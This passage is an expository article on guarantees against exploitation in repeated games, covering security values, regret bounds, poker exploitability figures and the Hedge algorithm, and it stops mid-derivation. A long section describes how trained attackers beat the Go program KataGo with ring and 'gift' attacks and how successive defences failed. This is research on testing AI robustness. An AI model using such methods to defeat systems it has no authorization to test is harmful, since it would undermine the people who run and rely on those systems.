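# Guarantees against exploitation for learning agents: security values, regret bounds and non-exploitability

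## Repeated games, expected reward and three kinds of guarantee

In game theory and machine learning, a guarantee against exploitation is a proved limit on how much other players can lower an agent's reward, or raise their own, by the way they play against it. The agents considered here learn by facing the same kind of encounter many times and adjusting their choices to what they have seen. Such agents are already common in markets. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points to sellers on Airbnb, eBay and Google Ads that use algorithms. But an opponent can study how an agent adjusts and take advantage of it. For example, if a poker program folds more often after large bets, its opponents have a reason to make large bets. "Opponent" here means any other player, whether hostile, cooperative or indifferent, because a player pursuing only its own reward can do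 the same damage as a hostile one.

### Stage games, strategies and equilibrium

The mathematical setting is a repeated game, in which two or more players play the same stage game again and again. A stage game consists of a finite list of actions for each player and a table of rewards for every combination of actions. In each round, the players choose their actions simultaneously and then collect their rewards, which economists usually call "payoffs" or "utilities". Powers and Shoham's *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* scores an agent by its average reward per round, or by the limit of that average if the game never ends. Most work on exploitation uses this score or the total reward over a fixed number of rounds.

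Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example. In the table, the agent chooses the row, and each entry is the agent's reward. The opponent's reward is the negative of that entry.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A player can pick one action outright (a pure strategy) or draw its action at random from fixed probabilities (a mixed strategy). Its expected reward is then the average of the table's entries, each weighted by the probability that play lands on it. Take an agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, or (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for short. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it loses with its rocks, ties with its papers and wins with its scissors:

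1/2 × (−1) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = −0.25.

So the agent loses a quarter of a point per round on average against constant paper. It averages 0 against constant rock and +0.25 against constant scissors. Paper is therefore the opponent's best response, the strategy that earns the most against what the other player is doing.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) proves that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided that players may choose their actions at random. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability 1/3.

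In a zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, the two rewards in each cell add up to zero, so whatever one player gains the other loses. A game whose rewards add up to some other constant behaves the same way. Games without this restriction are general-sum games, and they can have outcomes that both players like or both dislike.

### The security value and the minimax theorem

An agent that knows nothing about its opponent can still ask what it is sure to get. For each of its mixed strategies there is some reply that hurts it most, and the expected reward against that reply is the strategy's worst case. The highest worst case over all its strategies is the agent's security value, and a strategy that attains it is a maximin strategy:

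security value = max over x of min over y of u(x, y),

where x is the agent's mixed strategy, y the opponent's, and u(x, y) the agent's expected reward. One can picture the agent announcing its probabilities and the opponent then replying in the most damaging way. The opponent learns the probabilities but not the action the agent will draw. If it could see the draw as well, it would win every round of rock-paper-scissors and no mixing would help.

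This number has several names. Shoham and Leyton-Brown use both "security level" and "safety level", while Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, use "safety value". Powers and Shoham call it the "security value" and use "safety" for the requirement that an algorithm's average reward come close to it.

In zero-sum games the security value has a special standing because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. For any finite two-player zero-sum game there is a single number v, the value of the game, such that

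max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = v = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

The first player has a mixed strategy that earns at least v in expectation whatever the second does, and the second has one that holds the first to at most v in expectation. The theorem fails with pure strategies alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the left side would then be −1, because an opponent can beat any action it foresees, and the right side would be +1, whereas with mixing both are 0. The theorem also implies that the maximin strategies in a two-player zero-sum game are exactly the strategies that appear in Nash equilibria, so an agent that plays its part of any equilibrium is safe.

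*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a strategy's exploitability as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case reward. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it as how much a fully rational opponent can earn above the value. In a zero-sum game the two definitions give the same number. For the agent that plays (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the worst-case reward is −0.25 and the value is 0, so its exploitability is 0.25. A strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε, so this one is 0.25-safe.

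### Chicken, where the worst case is a poor description of the harm

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) uses the following rewards, with the row player's reward first in each cell.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
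| **Dare** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

A player who always yields gets at least 0.25. Daring with any positive probability lowers this guarantee, because a player who dares gets 0 if the opponent also dares. Each player's security value is therefore 0.25.

Suppose the column player dares in every round and makes it known that it always will. The row player's best response is to yield every round, which earns it 0.25 instead of 0 and gives the column player 1. The row player receives its full security value, so the standard of the previous paragraphs is met, but in the ordinary sense of the word the column player has exploited it. If the two had taken turns daring, each would have averaged (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625 per round. The row player gets less than half of that because it responds sensibly to the column player's daring, and the column player keeps daring because it expects this response.

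Equilibrium does not protect a player here either. Chicken has two equilibria in pure strategies, one for each choice of who yields, and a third in which each player yields with probability 1/3 and expects 1/3 of a point. Equilibrium theory does not determine which one will be played. An equilibrium strategy is automatically safe in a two-player zero-sum game, but not in Chicken, where daring belongs to one of the equilibria and guarantees nothing.

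A player's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn by committing to a fixed mixed strategy to which the other player then best-responds. If the other player has several best responses, the usual definition assumes it chooses the one that is best for the committed player. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) also uses this definition. In Chicken the Stackelberg value is 1, the largest reward in the table, and committing to dare achieves it. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0, because the responder wins on average against any mixture other than the uniform one.

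### Three questions about a learning agent

The two games show that "can this agent be exploited?" runs several questions together.

One kind of guarantee, safety, concerns how little the agent can end up with. It is measured against the security value and depends only on the agent's own rewards, not on what the opponent gets or what the agent could have received otherwise.

Regret measures how much more reward an agent could have had. An agent that plays rock-paper-scissors uniformly at random is perfectly safe, but it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays paper. It would have won every round by always playing scissors, so it misses an average of one point per round. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give a more extreme example. One action gives a reward of 100 if the opponent goes left and slightly less than 1 if the opponent goes right, while the other gives 2 on the left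 and 1 on the right. The maximin strategy is the second action, which protects a tiny amount of reward on the right at the risk of forgoing 98 on the left. In a repeated game, the usual measure is external regret, which compares the agent's total reward with that of the best single action in hindsight. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) stress in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that this comparison treats the opponent's moves as fixed. This matters in Chicken. If the column player dares in every round, the best single action is to yield every time, so a row player who does this has no external regret even though it is being exploited.

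The remaining question is what an opponent gains by how it treats the agent, and it has two versions. A learner is non-manipulable if an opponent that varies its play, for example by training the learner into one habit and then switching, does no better in the long run than it could with a fixed mixed strategy. This rules out trickery but not bullying, because the column player in Chicken earns the highest reward in the game without ever varying its play. Non-exploitability, as DiGiovanni and Tewari define it, is meant to address bullying. It requires, roughly, that an opponent cannot profit from a policy that denies the learner a fair reward, which they suggest is 0.625 in Chicken.

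In a zero-sum game, a guarantee on the agent's reward also limits the opponent's. Let v be the agent's security value. The opponent's reward is the agent's with the sign reversed, so "the agent averages at least v − ε against everyone" and "nobody averages more than −v + ε against the agent" are the same statement. By the minimax theorem, −v is also the opponent's Stackelberg value. If the agent secures v, the opponent therefore cannot gain more by varying its play over time than it could have by committing to a strategy in advance. Deng and colleagues prove the corresponding result for learners. If the learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, then in any constant-sum game the opponent's total reward is at most T times its Stackelberg value, plus a term that also grows more slowly than T.

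The two definitions of non-exploitability do not fully coincide. An agent that always plays (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) learns nothing, so an opponent cannot steer it and does best by playing paper every round. The agent then loses an average of 0.25 a round. It still passes the test in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) as informally worded, because the opponent cannot do better than by playing a fixed mixed action. It fails Hartline's definition, which compares the opponent's reward with the Stackelberg value. The definitions agree for learners with vanishing regret, since an opponent that commits to one mixture already gets about its Stackelberg value from them.

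This connection no longer holds in general-sum games, because the opponent's gain doesn't have to come out of the agent's reward. In Chicken, the agent can get only its security value while the opponent gets the highest reward in the table. Deng and colleagues show that an opponent can also gain by tricking a learner. In some games where the learner has three actions, the opponent can earn strictly more than its Stackelberg value, round after round, against several of the most popular learning algorithms. Conversely, an agent can limit the opponent's reward without protecting its own. If the agent in Chicken answers the bully by daring back, both rewards fall to 0, which is below the agent's security value. Threatening to dare back may well deter an opponent that is still deciding how to play, but if the opponent has truly committed, the agent gives up its safety guarantee by carrying out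 the threat.

### How to read a guarantee

Powers and Shoham state their safety requirement with unusual care, which makes it a useful example. For any ε > 0 and δ > 0, there must be a number of rounds T₀ such that, over any longer game and against any opponent, the agent's average reward is at least its security value minus ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. T₀ may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes and the spread of the rewards. A guarantee that drops or alters any of these conditions can be much weaker than it sounds.

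The meaning of a guarantee depends first on its benchmark. "Low regret" may mean a small shortfall from the best fixed action in one paper and from a quite different benchmark in another. Against arbitrary opponents, DiGiovanni and Tewari measure regret from the security value, so their low regret in that case is what other papers call safety. The meaning of "safe" also varies. It normally means guaranteeing the value of the game, but large poker games are too big for anyone to compute an exact equilibrium. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) therefore replaces the value of the game with the worst-case reward of the agent's approximate strategy, which is a sensible but lower floor.

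Guarantees also differ in the opponents they cover. Powers and Shoham require safety against every opponent but near-optimal reward only against a chosen class, which for the algorithm they present consists of opponents that draw their actions from the same distribution in every round. What the opponent can see also matters. Karlin and Peres distinguish oblivious opponents, who may know the agent's algorithm but do not react to its actual random choices, from adaptive ones, who respond to the agent's past actions.

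A bound on expected reward does not account for luck. Uniform play in rock-paper-scissors has an expected reward of 0 in every round, but it loses a third of the rounds on average. Its average reward has a standard deviation of about 0.08 over 100 rounds and about 0.008 over 10,000. A high-probability guarantee covers the reward the agent actually collects, but it includes some slack and has a small probability δ of failing.

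Finally, the guarantee has to specify when it holds. Uniform play meets its bound in each round separately. A bound on the average over a finite number of rounds is looser, because wins in some rounds can offset losses in others. An agent that wins ten rounds and then loses ten averages 0, as does one that loses the first ten and wins the next ten. Such a bound is more useful the shorter its horizon. For Powers and Shoham's own algorithm, T₀ grows with the cube of 1/ε, so halving the permitted shortfall makes T₀ eight times as long. The weakest guarantees concern only the limit, and Powers and Shoham criticise earlier criteria for multi-agent learning on this ground. An agent that loses every one of its first million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and then plays uniformly forever has a long-run average of 0, so it counts as safe under such a guarantee.

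## Measuring what an opponent can take from a fixed agent

If an agent stops learning and keeps its current strategy, finding its worst case is an optimisation problem, and the size of the game determines whether it can be solved exactly. Rock-paper-scissors takes only a few multiplications, and a computer can find the agent's worst case in a small poker game in a fraction of a second. Go is too large for an exact answer, so researchers train an attacker against the frozen agent and count the attacker's wins.

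### The linear program for a table of rewards

When the agent's probabilities are fixed, its worst case is its lowest expected reward against any single column of the table. The opponent cannot lower this reward further by mixing columns, because the agent's expected reward against a mixture is a weighted average of its expected rewards against the individual columns, and an average is never below its lowest term.

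Finding the agent's best strategy means comparing all possible mixtures, which a linear program does exactly. Let x₁, …, xₘ be the agent's probabilities and u(i, j) its reward when it plays row i against column j. The program is:

maximise v, subject to

x₁u(1, j) + … + xₘu(m, j) ≥ v for every column j,

x₁ + … + xₘ = 1, and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

Here v is a lower bound on the agent's expected reward, enforced by one constraint for each action the opponent could take. The largest v that satisfies every constraint is the security value, and the action probabilities that achieve it are a maximin strategy. The program does not use the opponent's rewards, so it also works for general-sum games such as Chicken. In a zero-sum game, the opponent can solve the dual program, which minimizes an upper bound on the agent's expected reward. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the two optimal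 values are equal, which is one way to prove the minimax theorem.

Suppose a win with rock in rock-paper-scissors gives the winner 2 and the loser −2, while other wins still give 1 and −1. The game is still symmetric, so its value v is still 0. The constraint for an opponent who plays rock is then x_paper ≥ 2x_scissors. The constraint for paper is x_scissors ≥ x_rock, and the one for scissors is 2x_rock ≥ x_paper. All three can hold together only as equalities, which gives 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors. An agent that still plays each action a third of the time now averages (0 + 1 − 2)/3 = −1/3 against constant rock, so its exploitability is 1/3. The safe strategy plays rock less often than in the standard game, even though rock wins more, because the opponent can also win 2 with rock.

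### The best response in a card game

A poker strategy specifies an action for every card the player might hold and every sequence of bets. Even for a tiny poker game, a table with one row per strategy would have an enormous number of rows. Working through the game tree, whose branches are the possible deals and bets, takes much less computation.

Hidden cards complicate this because a player cannot tell apart positions that differ only in the other player's card, and so must act the same way in all of them. Game theorists call such a group of positions an information set. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, describe Kuhn poker, a game small enough to work through by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player bets another chip or passes.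 If the first player passes, the second may bet. A player facing a bet either calls it with a chip or folds, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins. When both players use equilibrium strategies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

The computation goes down the tree and back up. On the way down, it records how likely the deal and the frozen agent's choices make each position, leaving out the opponent's choices. On the way up, it averages over the agent's moves. At each of the opponent's information sets, it sums each action's weighted reward across all the positions in the set and keeps the action with the highest total. The value at the top of the tree is the best-response value. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

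Take an agent in the first seat that always bets with a king, passes with a queen and then calls a bet two-thirds of the time. In one of the equilibria, this agent would also bluff with a third of its jacks. Suppose it bluffs with half of them. An opponent who holds the queen and faces a bet is now up against a king with probability 2/3 and a jack with probability 1/3. Calling earns 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 2 = −2/3 on average, while folding earns −1, so the opponent should call. Had the agent bluffed with a third of its jacks, calling and folding would both have come to −1. The opponent's best choices at its other information sets stay the same. Its average rewards for the six equally likely deals are:

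| Agent's card | Opponent's card | Agent bluffs 1/3, opponent folds queens to a bet | Agent bluffs 1/2, opponent calls with queens |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | Queen | −1 | −2 |
| King | Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | King | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| Queen | Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Jack | King | 4/3 | 3/2 |
| Jack | Queen | 1/3 | 3/2 |
| **Average** | | **1/18** | **1/9** |

The opponent now loses more to kings but wins more than that back from jacks. Its average winnings double from 1/18 to 1/9 of a chip per hand, so the agent's exploitability in this seat is the increase of 1/18, or about 0.056 chips per hand. A program that mistakenly let the opponent fold to kings and call jacks would compute a larger number, but no opponent could win that much without seeing the agent's cards.

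### NashConv and some figures for poker

An agent usually has to play both seats. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use NashConv, which adds up the agent's shortfalls in the two seats:

NashConv = (v₁ − w₁) + (v₂ − w₂),

where vᵢ is the value of the game for seat i and wᵢ is the agent's worst-case reward there. In a zero-sum game v₁ + v₂ = 0, so NashConv is simply −w₁ − w₂, the sum of what a best-responding opponent earns from each side of the table. Two passes through the tree are enough, and nobody needs to know the value of the game. Suppose the Kuhn agent plays the second seat perfectly. Its NashConv is then 1/9 − 1/18 = 1/18.

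Timbers and colleagues define exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players, which gives 1/36 of a chip per hand for this agent. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, also halve NashConv, but Ponsen and colleagues call the undivided sum "exploitability". Published figures for the same agent can therefore differ by a factor of two, as well as in their units.

The figures below are per player, so those from Timbers and colleagues are half their reported NashConv. Leduc poker has six cards and two rounds of betting. The hold'em game is two-player Texas hold'em with four options (fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything), and it still has 4.4 × 10¹³ information sets. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

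| Game | Strategy | Exploitability per hand | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | Uniformly random | 2.37 | the game's reward units |
| Leduc | Trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 2.39 | the game's reward units |
| Leduc | Twelve distorted equilibrium strategies (Caen and colleagues) | 0.15 to 1.26 | big blinds |
| Leduc | Computed equilibrium (Caen and colleagues) | below 0.000001 | big blinds |
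| Hold'em, four options | Always folds | 0.75 | big blinds |
| Hold'em, four options | Always calls | 1.17 | big blinds |
| Hold'em, four options | Uniformly random | 4.40 | big blinds |

A player who always folds loses its forced bet every hand, half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, for an average loss of 0.75 big blinds per hand. In the hold'em game, a strategy with a higher exploitability than this loses more against its worst-case opponent than it would by folding every hand. The A2C agent did slightly worse than random play after 100,000 games of training.

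The hold'em strategies in the table are simple enough that their exact values can be derived analytically. For strategies that can't be analysed this way, Timbers and colleagues consider the full calculation barely feasible in limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed and there are about 10¹⁴ decision points. No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points and Go about 10¹⁷⁰.

### When the tree is too large

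When the agent is fixed, an attacker faces a one-player problem, which reinforcement learning is designed to solve. The attacker can play the agent many times and learn what works against it. The method of Timbers and colleagues combines this learning with search. Before each move, the attacker samples the agent's hidden cards according to their probability given the agent's play so far. It then simulates how the game could continue, using a neural network trained on its earlier games to guide the search.

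Whatever the attacker wins is a lower bound on exploitability. If x is the agent's strategy, y the attacker's and v the value of the game, then

exploitability of x ≥ v − u(x, y) for every y,

because the best response does at least as well as y. One good attacker therefore proves that the agent is weak. A bad attacker proves nothing, because a guarantee would have to cover every y, including those that nobody has tried.

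Timbers and colleagues tested attackers on strategies with known weaknesses. In Leduc poker, their neural network attacker found 86% of the NashConv of random play and 93% of that of the A2C agent. In the hold'em game, it found 99% for random play but only 69% for a very simple opponent that always calls. An older method, local best response, searches only a short way ahead and evaluates positions as if the opponent always calls. It found 99% for the player that always calls but only 65% for random play. Each method therefore missed about a third of a weakness that the other found almost entirely.

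Their attack on a chess version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, failed more completely. The attacker beat a copy saved early in training but not the copies saved later. Timbers and colleagues think that it never won a game against the later copies and so had nothing to learn from. The later copies could still be beaten, since even with search the program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish at any setting above level 5. The attacker failed because it was hard to get a first win, which is little evidence of how much a better attacker could win.

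A learned attacker also takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker the exact calculation takes 30 microseconds and the learned one takes 150 seconds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search that takes less computation, needs no training and looks for situations in which a trained agent fails. It too can show that a weakness exists but not that there are none.

### The attacks on KataGo

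*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) traces this kind of attack to 2020 work by Adam Gleave and others, who trained attackers against simulated humanoid robots that had learned zero-sum contests by self-play. The robots were below human level, so they may have lost only because their skill was limited.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture an opponent's group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

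The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It started from random play, faced progressively stronger versions of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's replies instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the attacker would.

The first successful attacker took 20.4 days to train on one V100 (a data-centre graphics processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, then ended the game by passing too. Under these rules, stray stones that human players would remove as dead can cost the other side its territory. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar exploit in their own Go program in 2020, and noted that human players would have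 scored the game as a win for the program. One could fairly call this exploit a technicality. A simple rule against early passing stopped it, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious attack. The new attacker induces KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version running at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. If the players alternate colours, the value of Go is half a win per game, so this result puts KataGo's exploitability at at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. More search helped KataGo a little. The attacker still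 won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The 95% margin on this small sample is roughly 58% to 84%, but even the low end is remarkable for an attacker that loses to human amateurs.

In a game that ends in a win or a loss, exploitability alone is a coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. The first program's exploit takes more computation to find, which is why the Go studies carefully report the compute used in training. The ring attack, which the literature calls the cyclic attack, took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues put it at 10%. They agree on the attacker's training compute but differ in their estimates of KataGo's.

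People could learn the attack too. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Others reproduced the attack by hand against four more Go programs, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The human version probably transferred better because a person can adapt the attack to a program that responds differently.

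### The defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the defended versions, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tried two more defences. For the first, they spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. For the second, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges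 large rings. The new program reached roughly top human level and beat professionals in two games out of three.

New attackers beat all of the defended programs:

| Defended program | Program's visits per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (undefended) | 4,096 | Original ring attack | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained ring attack | 47% | 13% |
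| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" attack | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained ring attack | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Retrained ring attack | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained ring attack | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | New ring attack | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ninth-round attacker, trained longer | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Retrained ring attack | 78% | 467% |

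The gift attack works differently. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. The 467% for the vision transformer is only weak evidence that the defence succeeded, because the program had just 563 GPU-days of training and most of the attacker's compute went into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack took about 400 more GPU-days.

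Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more training on ring positions would make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. The table gives this little support so far. Between May 2023 and May 2024, the attacker's share of the compute did not rise, and its win rate at 4,096 visits went up. The nine rounds helped more at high search levels, where the new attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to only 4% at 4,096. But the resulting program was weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo of 2022. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

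Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more encouraging result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games that Wang's group supplied, the network cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, the test used recorded games. Each defence in the table also did well against attacks it had already been exposed to, but failed when someone trained a new one.

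### Does high average strength imply low exploitability?

There are reasonable grounds to expect that it would. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which nobody can exploit in a zero-sum game. Wang and colleagues also cite an argument that real games become more transitive as skill rises (if A beats B and B beats C, then A nearly always beats C). KataGo is a clear counterexample, because it beats professionals but loses to the attacker, which in turn loses to amateurs.

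An agent's average strength is measured over the opponents it happens to meet, while its exploitability depends on the single opponent that does best against it. If that opponent never turns up, the average doesn't reflect how badly the agent would do against it. In self-play KataGo met only itself, and large rings of stones are rare in those games, so it had little chance to learn about them.

In poker, a player can lose far less to an equilibrium strategy than to a best response. Caen and colleagues built their twelve Leduc opponents by distorting an equilibrium strategy only where it already chose between actions at random. An equilibrium strategy randomizes only between actions that are equally good against an equilibrium opponent, so changing the proportions does not lower the player's expected winnings against that opponent. Similarly, someone who plays too much rock in rock-paper-scissors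 still breaks even against uniform play. The most distorted player, which raised far too often, lost 0.018 big blinds per hand to the equilibrium strategy over 9,000 hands, while a best response would have won 1.26 per hand from it. Results from a tournament against equilibrium players would not have been enough to distinguish this player from a nearly perfect one.

KataGo is still extremely strong on average. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played it in a three-game match with a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He lost the first game and won the next two. *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (이, 2026) reports these as the first consecutive official wins at that handicap. So the best human player needs two extra stones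 to win by ordinary play, whereas the ring attack had let a much weaker player give KataGo nine stones and still win. These were different versions of KataGo, and the newer one has had years of training against rings. Still, the former champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even at nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark was not a test, but it fits the record up to 2024.

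Tseng and colleagues stress that Go is also a favourable case for defenders. The program is far stronger than any human, the attacker can only make legal moves, and a novice can learn to avoid the targeted weakness in minutes. Their suggested remedies include training methods that maintain a population of opponents or aim directly at an equilibrium, and letting the program keep learning while an attacker studies it.

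An agent that keeps learning can still be attacked this way, even though its behavior changes between rounds. A learning algorithm is a fixed rule for choosing the next move from past rounds, and so is a language model with frozen weights that reads a record of earlier rounds before it acts. An opponent can train against such a rule to win the whole repeated game, just as Wang's attacker trained against KataGo. A guarantee for a learning agent therefore has to hold against opponents that know the learning rule.

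## Regret bounds and the worst-case reward they secure

Some learning rules keep the agent's average reward from falling far below its security value, even against an opponent that knows the rule and can predict everything about it except its random draws. They do this by limiting external regret, without computing a maximin strategy. Some of them don't require the agent to know the table of rewards.

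### External regret

Suppose a learner has K actions and plays T rounds. Let rₜ(i) be the reward that action i would have earned in round t, given what the opponent did, and let pₜ(i) be the probability with which the learner played it. The learner's total expected reward G, the total B of the best single action, and the external regret are then

G = Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i) rₜ(i),  B = max over i of Σₜ rₜ(i),  regret = B − G.

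An algorithm is no-regret if this difference grows more slowly than T for every sequence of rewards. The name is a little misleading, because only the regret per round has to approach zero, and the total usually keeps growing.

The obvious rule, called "follow the leader", is to play whichever action has the highest total reward so far. It works well against an opponent that draws its actions from the same distribution every round, but an opponent that knows the rule can predict the learner's action and beat it every time. No deterministic rule avoids this problem, so a no-regret learner has to randomise. Hartline gives a short proof for rewards between 0 and 1, in which the opponent gives 0 to the action it foresees and 1 to all the others. The learner earns nothing over T rounds, while some action that it chose in at most half of them would have earned at least T/2.

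### The Hedge algorithm and its bound

Hedge, also called multiplicative weights or exponential weights, goes back to work by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth (1994) and by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire (1997). It gives every action a weight, which starts at 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Play action i with probability pₜ(i) = wₜ(i)/Wₜ, where wₜ(i) is its current weight and Wₜ is the sum of all the weights.
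2. Find out what every action would have earned. If the agent knows the table of rewards, it only needs to see the opponent's action.
3. Multiply the weight of each action i by exp(η rₜ(i)), where η > 0 is a fixed learning rate.

An action's weight is therefore exp(η × its total reward so far). For example, a win in rock-paper-scissors might be worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, with η set to 0.03. If the opponent plays paper for the first 100 rounds, the totals are 100 for scissors, 50 for paper and 0 for rock. Hedge then plays scissors about 78% of the time, paper 18% and rock 4%, and no action's probability ever falls to zero.

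The proof of the regret bound tracks the sum of the weights, for rewards between 0 and 1. In one round the sum grows by the factor

Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ = Σᵢ pₜ(i) exp(η rₜ(i)),

which is the average of exp(ηX) when X is the reward of the action that the learner draws. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, holds that for any random X between 0 and 1 the logarithm of this average is at most η times the mean of X plus η²/8. (The second term comes from the variance, which cannot exceed 1/4.) The mean of X is the learner's expected reward in that round. Adding up the logarithms over all T rounds, and starting from W₁ = K, gives

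ln W_{T+1} ≤ ln K + ηG + η²T/8.

The final sum is also at least as large as the weight of the best action, which is exp(ηB). Hence ηB ≤ ln K + ηG + η²T/8, and dividing by η gives

B − G ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large because the learner is slow to find the best action. A large η makes the second term large because the learner overreacts to recent rewards. The two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln K / T), and the bound is then

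regret ≤ √(T ln K / 2).

With K = 3 and T = 10,000, the regret is at most about 74, or 0.0074 per round. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound per round. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, and is only 186 with 1,000 of them. Even in an easy case, where the opponent plays paper in all 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret is about 37, half the bound, and nearly all of it comes in the first few hundred rounds.

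The proof makes no assumption about how the opponent chooses. The opponent may know the algorithm, the current probabilities and every past draw, as long as it doesn't see the next draw before it moves. The bound covers only expected rewards, but a standard inequality for sums of this kind shows that, with 99% probability, bad luck reduces the agent's total reward by at most another 152 points over the 10,000 rounds. η depends on T, which the agent may not know. The agent can guess a short horizon, then restart with one twice as long each time the game outlasts the guess, but this makes the bound about 3.4 times as large.

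Another algorithm, follow the perturbed leader, gets a similar bound by giving each action a random bonus before adding up its rewards. The bonuses make it unlikely that a single round changes the leader, so the opponent gains little by targeting it. Hartline points out that drawing the bonuses once, at the start, protects the learner only if the rewards were fixed in advance. If the opponent reacts to past play, the learner should draw new bonuses every round, because its past actions reveal information about the old ones.

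### From low regret to the security value

Let v be the agent's security value and x* a maximin strategy, and let ȳ be the mixture in which each of the opponent's actions appears as often as the opponent actually played it. The total reward of a fixed action i is T × u(i, ȳ). So

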